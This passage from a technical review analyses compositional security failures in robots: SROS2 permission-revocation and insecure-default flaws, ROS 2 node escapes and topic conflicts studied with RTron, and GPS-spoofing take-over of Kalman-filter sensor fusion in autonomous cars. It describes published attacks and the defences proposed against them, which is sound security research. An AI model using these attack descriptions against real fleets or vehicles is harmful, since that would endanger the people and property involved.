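A permission system without working revocation could be called defective, and Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to a design flaw in ROS 2. Whether SROS2 is defective depends on its specification, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list the updating of certificates and keys among SROS2's limitations. It therefore seems to have worked as documented, but fleets with changing permissions needed more than it provided.

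DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) also observed, in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and does not keep checking its integrity. In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, a robot under an attacker's control cannot guarantee the secure operating system that DDS assumes.

The second vulnerability lies between the permissions file and DDS, which reads the file only when a participant starts. After a policy change, the robot must restart the affected programs for the new permissions to apply. A malicious robot can skip the restart and keep the old permissions on its existing connections. This vulnerability also passes the three-part test, because the new file is correct, DDS loads permissions when it is designed to, and the breach occurs only if the policy changes during operation. Like a stale camera image, the old permissions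 break a temporal contract.

The third vulnerability is an insecure default. SROS2's standard governance file configures DDS to encrypt the contents of messages but only sign the outer frame. Signing prevents tampering but leaves the frame readable, so another robot can find out which participants publish and subscribe to which topics. SROS2 is supposed to hide this information, so the governance file fails the first condition of the test. An inspector could find the fault by reading that file alone.

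This default had been public since OSV's *CVE-2019-19625* (2019), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities. Changing it may not be enough, because NVD's *CVE-2019-19627* records that SROS2 leaks information about nodes regardless of this setting.

The fourth vulnerability comes from plain-text permissions files that contain too much information. Deng and colleagues found that most of these files in official ROS 2 projects listed more than the node needed, including other nodes' permissions and security settings. A robot can learn these details by reading its own file. The vulnerability fails the third condition because the file discloses the information even on a computer with no connection to a robot. An owner can fix the problem by writing narrower permissions.

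### Blocked doors and a crash

Deng and colleagues tried the first three vulnerabilities in simulations of an airport, a campus and a clinic, all from an Open Robotics project. In the airport, a cleaning robot kept the permissions from its earlier tasks until it could control the automatic doors in all the cleaning zones. It then closed doors, which stopped other robots from finishing their work.

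On the campus, a robot kept its permission to publish on a topic that a second robot now used to report its location. The first robot sent false locations more often than the second sent true ones. The control station then planned a route from the wrong starting point, and the second robot followed it into an obstacle. This experiment combines a compositional failure with propagation, because the planner and the second robot's controller both worked properly but acted on false data.

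In the clinic, the attacking robot used the insecure default to record the other robots' locations every minute. The researchers could tell from these locations that one robot was patrolling between nurses' rooms, another was guiding people from the counter to the waiting area, and a third was making deliveries.

The researchers repeated the attacks on three small wheeled robots in a warehouse task from Amazon, with part of the computation in the cloud. Under the first two attacks, the victim robot drove into walls and other robots if its local obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot avoided collisions, but the attacks still disrupted its work because it stopped when the control station's commands conflicted with the obstacle avoidance.

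### What the model checker could miss

Deng and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. Sound means here that every reported violation corresponds to a state the real system can reach. Completeness would mean finding every violation, which no algorithm can do in general for a system with an arbitrary number of nodes and topics.

They argue that removing the validation functions is sound because it does not change how the communication functions interact. This seems a little too quick, because the checker could report a violation that never occurs in practice if the real code would stop with an error where the model continues. The researchers provide better evidence by tracing the counterexamples back to the source code and reproducing the first three vulnerabilities on physical robots.

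The method's limits on completeness are more serious for anyone who wants to use it to approve a robot. The researchers did not look for faults inside individual functions, such as poor handling of malformed inputs. They did not look for indirect leaks either, although they found by manual analysis that the pattern of encrypted network traffic can reveal who receives a message. A model with two nodes also cannot show a failure that needs three, just as testing every pair of components would miss the danger of combining the camera, wheels and network link.

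Detecting an attack on a running fleet would also have been difficult. Because ROS 2 topics are anonymous, a door controller could not tell whether a command came from the current cleaning robot or from a robot with outdated permissions. An owner could check network addresses against a list of expected connections, but to protect privacy, SROS2 disables the tool that produces such a list. SROS2 also kept no logs, which made it hard to identify the responsible robot afterwards. An attacker who used the insecure default only had to listen, which was even harder to notice.

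### Moving the check to the honest robots

Deng and colleagues proposed a repair based on private broadcast encryption, which lets a sender encrypt one message for a chosen group without revealing who is in it. The sender encrypts the message $m$ once with a random key $K$. It then encrypts $K$ and a key for verifying its signature with each permitted recipient's public key. It signs all of the encrypted data and broadcasts it with the signature.

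Each recipient also has to find its own copy of $K$ without outsiders learning whose copy it is. Recipient $i$ has a secret number $\alpha_i$ and a public value $g^{\alpha_i}$, where $g$ is a fixed element of a mathematical group. The sender chooses a random number $t$, includes $W = g^t$ in the package, and labels the recipient's copy with a hash (a scrambled digest) of $g^{t\alpha_i}$. The recipient can compute the same label by hashing $W^{\alpha_i}$, which equals $g^{t\alpha_i}$, but an outsider who knows neither $t$ nor $\alpha_i$ cannot.

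With this scheme, an old permissions file is no longer useful, because honest robots stop encrypting messages for a robot that has lost its right to subscribe and discard messages from one that has lost its right to publish. The owner still has to send the new lists of permitted robots to the honest ones, and a robot that is temporarily offline will keep using its old list until it receives the update. But honest robots will accept the update, whereas SROS2 depended on the malicious robot to give up its own access.

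Two verification tools found no violations in the scheme, and the three attacks no longer worked on the physical robots. The scheme added about 4 milliseconds to each communication. Processor use rose from 42.5% to 62.9% in a navigation task and from 45.2% to 72.3% in an exploration task, while memory use rose by roughly 70 megabytes in each.

Deng and colleagues consider the delay negligible because cloud-based robots already face much longer network delays. That comparison is less convincing for a fast control loop. The delay grows linearly when nodes pass data along a chain, so three connections would add about 12 milliseconds. At 100 messages a second, one arrives every 10 milliseconds, so the last node would be more than a full cycle behind. However, the implementation was in Python, and a C++ version would probably be faster.

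### Which repairs ROS 2 adopted

ROS 2 adopted a more conventional measure, the certificate revocation list, which names certificates that are no longer valid. ROS 2's release notes show that its connection to Fast DDS has passed on these lists since August 2021, and ROS 2's *Changelog for package rmw_dds_common* records wider support that September. This basic support was already in place when victomteng1997 (2021), in *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes*, reported the two synchronisation failures on SROS2's public issue tracker on October 1, 2021. Deng and colleagues say that, at their suggestion, ROS 2 added documentation for revoking certificates by hand, but that a complete, automatic solution was still missing.

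Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* presented revocation lists as a new feature of the 2022 release. According to SROS2's tutorial, the owner still has to revoke the certificate, generate the list, and link it into every enclave that should reject the revoked node. If one enclave lacks the list, its programs will presumably continue to accept the node.

Revocation also blocks the robot completely, so a robot that should lose only some of its permissions needs a new certificate. Fazzari explains that a permissions file is tied to the participant's name. The old file may therefore still match the new certificate unless the owner changes the name.

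The second vulnerability has been harder to settle. An SROS2 maintainer replied to victomteng1997 that a compromised node using its existing access was a common pattern in security, and asked what change they wanted. The issue was still open in February 2025. The question was reasonable, because cutting off a running program requires a way to act on a robot that may be offline or ignore commands. But an owner who withdraws a permission will expect it to stop working.

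*Set rtps_protection_kind to ENCRYPT by default* (Mayoral Vilches, 2019) proposed fixing the insecure default by encrypting the outer message frame. Another developer who had tried this thought the leak continued, and worried about the overhead of encrypting the same data twice. The proposal was still unmerged in March 2026.

### Later failures in the same system

In 2025, Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, studied robots that run packages from several developers. This is common. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined, 45 used packages from outside developers.

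A node could escape the restrictions on the program that created it. In ROS 2, these restrictions belong to an object called a context, and a new node normally inherits its parent's context. But a malicious node could create a new context with different settings and start another node in it. SROS2 also allowed any node with a suitable name to use an enclave's files, so a node that obtained another enclave's credentials could use that enclave's permissions. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot limited to the public area took control of a door to a private room.

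This weak connection between nodes and enclaves does not seem to be the root cause of the attack Deng and colleagues had found, in which a robot reuses old permissions, although Xia and colleagues describe it that way. In that attack, a robot can reuse a file that the owner issued to that same robot, so tying each file more closely to its node would not prevent it. The owner would still need a way to cancel the old file.

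Two of their other findings are clearer examples of compositional risk. Many developers use a bridge to connect ROS 2 programs to older ROS 1 programs. The bridge copies messages between topics with the same name. SROS2 protects the ROS 2 topics, but ROS 1 has no access control. A ROS 2 node without permission to read a camera's images could start a ROS 1 node, receive the images through the bridge, and send commands back to the camera. The bridge, SROS2 and ROS 1 all behave as documented, and removing the bridge makes the protected topic secure again.

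The other example involves Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. One of its nodes reads a restricted topic with information about the vehicle's condition and republishes much of it on an open topic for displaying errors. A node without permission to read the restricted topic can therefore get much of the same information from the open one. Every access decision is correct, but SROS2 does not track information as it moves between topics. The intermediary node is arguably also at fault, since Xia and colleagues note that it publishes details that an error display does not need. The leak involves a source, an intermediary and an eavesdropper, so a model with only two nodes could not represent it.

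Xia and colleagues told the ROS 2 team about the escape from restrictions, the weak link between nodes and enclaves, and the problem with the bridge. The team acknowledged and discussed all three. The researchers recommended restricting access to the internal functions that create contexts, tying each enclave to a specific node, and authenticating the sender of each message. Restricting access to those functions could break legitimate programs that use them.

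Other recent problems in secure ROS 2 systems come from faulty or compromised components. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) describe DDS products that misused a signature-checking function from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. An attacker with a valid certificate could create malicious participants and take full control of the network. The entries attribute the flaw to vendors' code that did not comply with the standard for verifying permissions. That code fails the first condition of the three-part test, even though the flaw arose where the DDS products used OpenSSL.

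The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack in which a tampered version of the SROS2 tools steals credentials as the owner creates them. The attacker can later impersonate a legitimate node, and the rest of the network, working correctly, will accept it. Because this is propagation from one compromised tool, replacing the tool and all the credentials it handled would remove the problem. The old permissions file is a different problem, because even a clean copy of the original SROS2 would still accept it.

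## Conflicts between shared functions in robot apps

SROS2 controls which nodes may publish on a topic, but two nodes with permission can still send a robot conflicting commands. An owner might reasonably let both a navigation program and a handheld remote control set the wheel speed. If both publish at once, the wheels receive two different speeds.

Software engineers call this the feature-interaction problem. It became notorious in telephone software, where companies kept adding features such as call forwarding to the same basic service. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining the system's overall behaviour. In one example, Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address, and then turns on automatic replies before a holiday. Alice's next message reaches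 Bob's real mailbox, which replies to her directly and reveals his identity. The example meets the three-part test for compositional risk because both services work as designed and Bob's identity leaks only when he uses them together.

Zave also stresses that some interactions are good, as when a personal directory replaces a caller's number with a friend's name. Someone using a tool that lists every interaction in a robot therefore still has to decide which ones are harmful.

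### Links through messages and through the world

In *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*, Xu, Zhang and Bao (2021) made the first systematic study of this problem in robot apps, which are sets of nodes that together perform a task such as navigation. They sorted 941 code repositories from the ROS platform, containing about 3,100 packages, into 17 function types such as localisation, path planning and speech generation. A program sorted most of the repositories by looking for keywords in their names, manifests and documentation, and the researchers sorted the rest by hand.

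They then drew an interaction graph with two kinds of link. A direct link exists where one function publishes a type of message that another subscribes to, such as the paths that the path planner sends to the path tracker. An indirect link passes through the physical world. When the path tracker drives the robot into another room, it changes the mapping function's sensor input, even if the two functions exchange no messages. SROS2's permissions cover only the direct links, because a node needs no permission to change a camera's view.

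The researchers checked the graph against 110 apps for 24 robots from ROS's showcase website, and it could represent all of them.

### Three kinds of conflict

The first kind, which Xu and colleagues call general risk, arises when several nodes write the same state. ROS matches publishers to subscribers by topic name and message type, and any number of nodes may publish on one topic, as *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) explains. In a home app that Xu and colleagues studied, one node publishes a destination to send the robot to search for an object. If a second node publishes another destination on the same topic, the robot immediately abandons the search.

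A mission-specific risk is an action that breaks a rule the user has set for the task. Such a rule might require a robot vacuum cleaner to stay off while someone is asleep, or a warehouse vehicle to recharge when its battery is low. The node that recognises the sleeper may be only indirectly linked to the node that drives the vacuum cleaner.

The remaining kind, robot-specific risk, arises when a robot moves too fast for its image processing. A robot that moves at speed $v$ and processes $f$ frames per second travels $d = v/f$ between frames. Suppose a floor marker marks a bedroom as off limits to the robot, and the camera can see the marker over 0.3 metres of travel.

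| Speed | Frames per second | Distance per frame | Frames that show the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 | 0.1 m | About 3 |
| 2 m/s | 10 | 0.2 m | 1 or 2 |
| 1 m/s | 5 | 0.2 m | 1 or 2 |
| 2 m/s | 5 | 0.4 m | 0 or 1 |

The robot still captures the marker in at least one frame if only its speed doubles or only its frame rate halves. If both happen, it misses the marker on about a quarter of its passes, assuming the frame timing is random. This is another example of Spera's joint rule.

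If the marker is visible over a distance $L$ and the software needs $k$ frames to recognise it, a robot moving at speed $v$ with a camera frame rate $f$ is sure to get enough frames only if $v \le fL/k$. At 5 frames per second and $L = 0.3$ m, this allows 1.5 m/s if one frame is enough but only 0.5 m/s if the software needs three.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation by raising a small robot's maximum speed from 0.22 to 2 m/s. The robot then travelled about nine times as far between frames, failed to detect an obstacle in time, and hit it.

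They left out processing delay because they consider it a problem inside one node. This seems wrong, because they define the delay as the time from detecting an obstacle to controlling the speed, and those steps usually involve several nodes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 0.6 metres before it reacts.

### How RTron finds and settles conflicts

Xu and colleagues built RTron, a system that searches an app for possible conflicts and inserts "coordination nodes" to settle them. RTron first runs the app in a simulator to obtain its graph of nodes and topics, then applies a few simple rules.

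| Conflict | What RTron looks for | What the coordination node can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | A topic with several publishers, or a node that subscribes to several topics of the same message type | Queue the messages, or pass on the one with the highest priority |
| Speed and images | A topic with "max_vel" in its name, or a node that receives images and publishes on a topic whose name contains a word such as "detect" or "face" | Lower the speed limit when the frame rate falls, or hold it at a fixed value |
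| Mission rule | Messages that report events, such as battery level, or command actions, such as wheel speed | Block an action while a condition holds |

RTron inserts a coordination node by renaming topics, so nobody has to change the original programs. The navigation program's speed commands then go to the coordination node, and the wheel driver subscribes only to that node's output. In one example, three nodes send speed commands: navigation, remote control, and a safety program that stops the robot near obstacles. The developer gives the safety program the highest priority. If it sends nothing for 0.2 seconds, the coordination node passes on the remote control's commands instead.

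To manage the conflict between speed and images, RTron can limit the robot's speed in proportion to the measured frame rate, using a constant the developer chooses. In the marker example, the right constant would be $L/k$, so the developer would need to know how far away the camera can see a marker and how many frames the software needs.

### Tests on 110 apps and four larger ones

Xu and colleagues report that RTron found all the risks in the 110 showcase apps, including 20 image-related nodes and 4 speed-related ones. Most of these apps do only one thing, so the researchers also tested four larger apps: a home robot, a small racing robot called AutoRace, and the self-driving systems Apollo and Autoware. RTron found 198 high-risk interactions in these four.

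| App | Nodes | High-risk interactions | Nodes added by RTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 21 | 35 | 16 |
| AutoRace | 25 | 81 | 29 |
| Apollo | 21 | 22 | 11 |
| Autoware | 38 | 60 | 19 |

Of the 198 interactions, 126 concerned shared state, 56 concerned mission rules, and 16 concerned speed or images. The home robot performs the most functions, but AutoRace had more than twice as many interactions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the way AutoRace's tasks all depend on each other to control one moving vehicle.

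The searches took about 10 seconds in total for the slowest app. Ten coordination nodes in a row added about 5 milliseconds of delay, which Xu and colleagues compare with a limit of 100 milliseconds for self-driving cars. But RTron more than doubled the number of nodes in AutoRace, and the extra nodes also use memory and processor time.

The researchers then attacked a real robot. They uploaded two packages to the ROS platform with hidden malicious code that would run only on their own robot. One package, presented as a safety program, published "turn right" commands until the robot crashed in a corridor. The other sent the robot to an area with poor wireless reception, where it stopped because it relied on a remote server for part of its computing. RTron prevented the first attack by giving priority to navigation and the second by blocking destinations in that area.

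The first result depends on knowing which node to distrust. Xu and colleagues recommend giving safety programs priority over navigation, and a developer who followed that advice here would have let the attack through. But if the safety program is trustworthy, giving navigation priority may cause the robot to ignore a genuine command to stop. *Function Interaction Risks in Robot Apps*, an extended version of the study by Xu, Bao and colleagues, reports that coordination nodes stopped every attack "when the policy is chosen correctly", but choosing the correct policy is a large part of the problem.

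### Malicious nodes and honest ones

Xu and colleagues assume that at least one node is malicious, so most of their cases are examples of propagation. The "turn right" attack fails the first condition of the three-part test because a safety program that deliberately crashes the robot does not meet its specification.

The speed conflict can occur without an attacker. Suppose the speed-setting node's specification allows up to 2 m/s, and the image-recognition node's specification sets a minimum of 5 frames per second. Both nodes meet their specifications, but the robot may miss the marker and enter the bedroom, breaching the household's privacy requirement. The breach disappears if the same speed-setting node runs on a robot with faster image processing, or if the same recognition node runs on a slower robot. Xu and colleagues present this case as an attack, but it passes the test and is probably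 their study's most useful contribution on compositional risk.

There is good evidence that non-malicious components interact badly in practice. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 bugs from ten ROS projects and found 83 between programs on the robot, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. One bug was a conflict over shared state that involved no attacker. A robot's configuration assigned the same joint to several controllers, and control of the joint failed.

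Many of the other bugs were ordinary defects in a single component. For example, a steering controller treated a position command as a velocity, contrary to its own documentation. Chen and colleagues did not record whether each component met its specification, so their study does not show how many bugs were compositional.

### Names, false alarms and trust

RTron's rules depend heavily on the names developers choose. If a developer named a topic "speed_limit" instead of "max_vel", the search for speed-related nodes would miss it. This may have happened with Autoware, where RTron found no speed-related nodes even though a self-driving system presumably sets a maximum speed somewhere.

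Relying on message types causes the opposite error, flagging conflicts that don't exist. Xu and colleagues write that nodes sending the same type of message to the same receiver are guaranteed to share a state. But one of the pairs they list in AutoRace is a lane detector's output and a maximum speed, which have nothing in common except that both are plain decimal numbers. In the home app, 8 of the 12 coordination nodes for shared state handle sensor data and status messages, which the researchers themselves say do not compete with each other.

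In the extended version, Xu and colleagues say that they checked every flagged interaction by hand and looked for any that RTron had missed, but they do not give a false-alarm rate. Their check seems to have confirmed only that each interaction matched the definition of a risk, not that it could cause harm. A developer who received 81 warnings about a 25-node robot would still have a lot of work to do.

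RTron can also miss connections that do not exist during the simulation. For example, the malicious code the researchers wrote created its publishers only at a set minute of the hour and on a robot with a particular network address. A developer who ran the package in a simulator on another computer would probably not see those connections.

The coordination nodes have to be trustworthy, since anyone who controls one can block or replace the commands that pass through it. The node that enforces mission rules is especially sensitive because one such node handles events and actions for the whole app. Xu and colleagues argue that the nodes' simple logic leaves little room for hidden malicious code, but they treat the hacking of a coordination node as out of scope.

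An attacker may be able to bypass RTron without hacking it. RTron relies on renamed topics. Xia and colleagues found that a malicious ROS 2 node that escapes its restrictions can change the renaming rules for the nodes it creates. Such a node could presumably publish directly to the wheel driver. Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ROS isolates nodes correctly.

### Later work on ROS 2

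The original RTron ran on ROS 1, which reached end of life on May 31, 2025, according to *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026). The extended version moved the method to ROS 2 and found 71 high-risk interactions in the ROS 2 edition of Autoware, compared with 60 in the older edition. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the newer edition's additional functions. Ten coordination nodes added less than 5 milliseconds of delay.

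Xia and colleagues studied the narrower problem of packages that accidentally use the same topic name, and wrote a tool that finds topic names in source code without running it. The tool found 92.6% of 539 topics identified by hand, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. It could reveal some connections that a simulation misses, but developers cannot always remove a shared topic. Many packages need the topic /tf, which carries the positions of a robot's parts and surroundings. An attacker who published false positions there made a simulated Autoware vehicle misjudge its own location.

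*Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) covers conflicts between communication settings, such as how reliably DDS delivers messages. It introduces QoS Guard, a tool that checks these settings against 41 rules before the robot starts.

A check before launch cannot detect a camera slowing down during operation. *ros2probe* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the graph of a running ROS 2 system and measures how often nodes publish on each topic. The tool could supply the frame rate for RTron's speed rule without adding a monitoring node for each image-processing program.

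*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) takes a stricter approach to shared state, allowing at most one publisher per topic to make ROS 2 predictable. When two nodes publish on the same topic every 100 milliseconds, the order in which their messages arrive depends on network delays and on which node runs first. The same two trustworthy programs can therefore leave a robot with different final commands on different runs. The one-publisher rule removes the simplest form of this conflict, but it also excludes many existing robots.

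When several nodes need to influence the same motor, some methods select one feature and disable the others, roughly as RTron's priority rule does. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, 2023) criticises these methods and proposes temporarily relaxing one or more of the conflicting requirements so that every feature can still do part of its job. For instance, a delivery robot might accept a later arrival time so that it can slow down enough to read the markers. This is sensible for requirements that can be partly met, but not for all-or-nothing rules such as a ban on entering a bedroom.

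## Position sensors that become exploitable when they are fused

RTron settles most conflicts between commands by choosing one node's command. A self-driving car that receives conflicting positions from its sensors usually blends them instead, a process called sensor fusion.

A car needs to know its position to within a few centimetres to stay in its lane, and no single sensor provides that accuracy. A GPS receiver works almost anywhere under an open sky, but signals reflected off buildings can distort the position it calculates. A lidar locator compares laser scans with a stored map and is very accurate, except in rain or fog or where the street has changed since it was mapped. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but its errors accumulate. Fusion combines the sensors' readings so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses.

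*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found that sensor fusion usually protects cars against GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals, but sometimes fails badly. A receiver can lock onto the false signals because civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. Many engineers had also expected fusion to protect cars against this attack because the lidar would pull the car's estimated position back to the right place.

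### How a Kalman filter weighs its sensors

Most of these systems use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of its own uncertainty. Inertial data move the estimate forward, which increases the uncertainty, and each GPS or lidar reading then corrects it. In one dimension, the correction is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R},$$

where $x$ is the estimate, $z$ the reading, $P$ the variance of the estimate and $R$ the variance of the sensor. The correction also reduces the filter's variance to $(1-K)P$.

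Suppose $R = 0.04$, which corresponds to a typical error of 20 centimetres. If $P = 0.01$, then $K = 0.2$, and a reading that is wrong by 1 metre moves the estimate by 0.2 metres. If $P = 0.16$, then $K = 0.8$, and the same reading moves it by 0.8 metres. The larger shift is sensible when errors are random, because a filter with a poor estimate should rely more on new data.

Most systems also have an outlier check, which rejects a reading if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds a limit, usually 3.841. Random errors exceed that limit about 5% of the time. The check would reject the 1-metre error in both cases, since the expression equals 20 and 5, but it would accept smaller errors.

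| Filter variance $P$ | Weight $K$ | Largest error accepted | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.44 m | 0.09 m |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.88 m | 0.70 m |

The more uncertain filter accepts an error twice as large and gives it four times the weight, so the estimate moves eight times as far.

Now suppose a correct lidar reading arrives, also with $R = 0.04$. In the first case, it is 0.09 metres from the estimate, so the filter accepts it and begins to correct the error. In the second case, the false reading has reduced the filter's variance to 0.032, so the check allows a disagreement of only 0.53 metres. The lidar reading is 0.70 metres away, and the filter rejects it. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect, in which the false source dominates the estimate and the filter rejects as an outlier the sensor that could have corrected it. These figures leave out the small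 uncertainty that the inertial step adds between readings.

### Results on recorded drives

Their main target was the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo, which runs robotaxis in China. The software's average error is about 5 centimetres. They assumed that an attacker could control the position computed by the GPS receiver and track the car's true position, but could not see or change anything inside the filter.

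An error in the estimated position moves the car off course, because the car constantly steers towards the centre of its lane based on that estimate. If the estimate shifts to the right, the car moves left. On a local road, a shift of 0.895 metres takes the car off the pavement and 2.405 metres takes it into the oncoming lane. Apollo's obstacle detection does not prevent this, because only the localisation software checks whether the car is in its lane.

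The researchers first searched for the worst possible false readings in ten-second windows of a four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of the windows, even the worst readings could not shift the position estimate by 0.895 metres. In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. But in 14% of the real windows, it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. According to the logs, the filter had begun rejecting the lidar as an outlier.

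Take-overs were strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter at the start and high uncertainty in the lidar's position. Both come from ordinary noise and imperfect software, so an attacker cannot choose when they occur. Shen and colleagues therefore designed FusionRipper, an attack that exploits these conditions when they arise.

They tested the attack on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a public dataset collected by KAIST, a South Korean university. Given up to two minutes, the attack pushed the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took under 30 seconds on average. On the Apollo drive, random false positions pushed the estimate to the off-road distance in only 3.7% of attempts and to the oncoming-lane distance in 0.2%.

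The researchers got the high success rates by trying many combinations of attack settings on each drive and using the best one. The averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7% when they chose the settings in advance from other drives by the same car. The KAIST data lacked the map that the lidar locator needs, so they assumed perfect lidar positions, which probably made the attack harder.

They also inserted the false positions into recorded data rather than broadcasting signals at a real car. To test whether the attack would still work in a complete driving system, they let Apollo's steering respond to the false position estimate. The attack's success rate on the Apollo drive fell only slightly, from 98% to 97% for making the car leave the road and from 97% to 93.9% for making it enter the oncoming lane. In a simulator, the full system hit a road barrier and a stop sign.

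### Is the failure compositional?

All the components seem to have met their specifications. The GPS receiver computed a position from the signals it received, and nobody had specified that they would be genuine. The lidar locator reported the right position and gave a larger variance when its match with the map was poor. The filter weighted its inputs by their variances, and the outlier check rejected readings far from the estimate. The car still left the road, although its designers expected it to tolerate one false source.

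Whether separating the sensors ends the breach depends on which one an engineer removes. Without GPS, the lidar and inertial sensor would keep the car in its lane, at least in good weather with a current map. Removing lidar instead would leave the car in at least as much danger as before. Shen and colleagues found that when GPS was the only source of position, the error grew exponentially, much as it does during a take-over.

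The GPS receiver is therefore vulnerable to false signals even without fusion, and the spread of a false position from the receiver to the steering is propagation. The compositional failure is that the correct lidar readings fail to provide the protection they should. A Kalman filter is accurate if sensor errors are random and the reported variances describe them. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, an attacker breaks this assumption while the receiver continues to report an ordinary variance.

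Counting the sensors also overstates the redundancy. The car has three kinds of sensor but only two independent sources of absolute position, because the inertial sensor measures only changes. When GPS and lidar disagree, the filter's estimate acts as the tiebreaker, even though earlier false readings may already have shifted it.

### Replications and disclosure

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the take-over effect in Apollo and in Shenlan, an open-source fusion system. It also found that the car's motion influences the effect. In simulations without sensor noise, the filter gave GPS more weight as the car accelerated, and the same false offset moved the estimate further at higher speeds. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link with the inertial measurements, perhaps because they examined only one four-minute drive.

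An attack based on these findings took the car off the road in 82% of attempts and put it in the oncoming lane in 73.5%. In the same comparison, FusionRipper succeeded in 59.5% and 45.5% of attempts, well below its original results. Zhang and colleagues added large errors to the false positions, but Shen and colleagues still achieved 84.3% and 74.2% with three times the normal error. The success rates therefore seem to depend a lot on the details of the test, although the effect is real. Zhang and colleagues also made a small autonomous vehicle running Apollo hit a kerb at low speed, again by inserting false positions into its data. *Anomaly detection and secure position estimation* (2025) describes another attack that defeats both fusion and the outlier check.

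Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software available to the researchers, so the number of vulnerable commercial cars is unknown. They reported in Synced (2021) that they had contacted 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating and one had started on a fix. On their project website, *FusionRipper*, they explain that the attack does not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps to its lane mainly by camera and relies on a human driver to take over.

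### Adding an independent check

Shen and colleagues considered several defences. A receiver can check for unusual signal strength or check the direction signals come from, but advanced attackers can evade some of these checks. Cryptographic authentication would stop attackers from forging signals but not from replaying genuine ones, and it requires changes to satellites and receivers. More accurate lidar positioning would make take-overs rarer, but these tests already used high-end equipment.

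They considered it more promising to compare the fused position with a camera that detects lane markings. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built such a defence, called LD³. Let $r_i$ be the difference between the car's distance from the lane centre according to the fusion software and according to the camera. LD³ keeps a running total,

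$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In their main test, $b$ was 0.6 metres and $\tau$ was 0.1. Differences in normal driving stayed below 0.6 metres, so the total remained at zero, but a single difference of more than 0.7 metres would trigger the alarm.

LD³ detected the attack in all 562 test cases without a false alarm, but these tests probably made detection too easy. The researchers shifted the fused position in one direction and the camera's measurement by the same amount in the other, so a 36-centimetre error produced a 72-centimetre difference between them. In a real car, both measure the distance to the same lane centre, so the difference should be about 36 centimetres and the alarm would come later. LD³ also detected every attack in the researchers' simulator tests, which did not have this problem.

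The car still has to steer while it brakes, so an alarm alone does not make it safe. On one highway drive, a simpler version of LD³ detected the attacks but kept steering by the fused position, and the car left its lane by the attacker's target distance in more than 75% of cases. The full version combines the fused position with the camera's position estimate and gives less weight to whichever has recently shown the car further from the lane centre. With this rule, the car always stopped inside its lane.

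Shen, Luo and colleagues also tested LD³ on a vehicle-sized chassis at up to 4 metres per second. Without the defence, the chassis drifted more than 2 metres and someone had to stop it by remote control. With LD³, it stopped within about 10 centimetres of the lane centre. The lane information came from a map and the chassis's true position, so the test did not show how well the camera would have worked.

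LD³ has other limits. It needs lane markings, although only 15 of 1,813 simulated attacks reached their goal on roads without them. An attacker who knew the threshold could shift the car by up to 0.7 metres without raising an alarm, or 1.29 metres during a rare camera error. Stopping in a highway lane is also dangerous, and an attacker who fooled only the camera could presumably trigger a stop. The researchers did not test simultaneous attacks on the camera and the fused position, which they considered very hard to coordinate.

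*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model as the independent check. The paper's reason is that a false route can match both the car's real movements and the road network, so numerical consistency checks cannot detect it. The model will help only if it can detect errors that the navigation system misses.

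### Drones, legged robots and teams

Kalman filters are just as common in other robots. Shen and colleagues tested two filters designed for general robotics, one of them originally for drones, and FusionRipper succeeded every time. Even random false positions moved the position estimate off the road in over 95% of attempts. But these filters performed poorly on the test drive even without an attacker, with errors of 1 to 2 metres.

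The widely used drone software PX4 has a similar outlier check. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), PX4 treats prolonged rejection of a sensor as a sign of spoofing or another abnormality. During a take-over, this rule could flag the wrong sensor, because the filter would be rejecting the correct one.

The effect also occurs in systems that estimate a device's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviews work showing that an attacker could control the fused result through a single dominant sensor.

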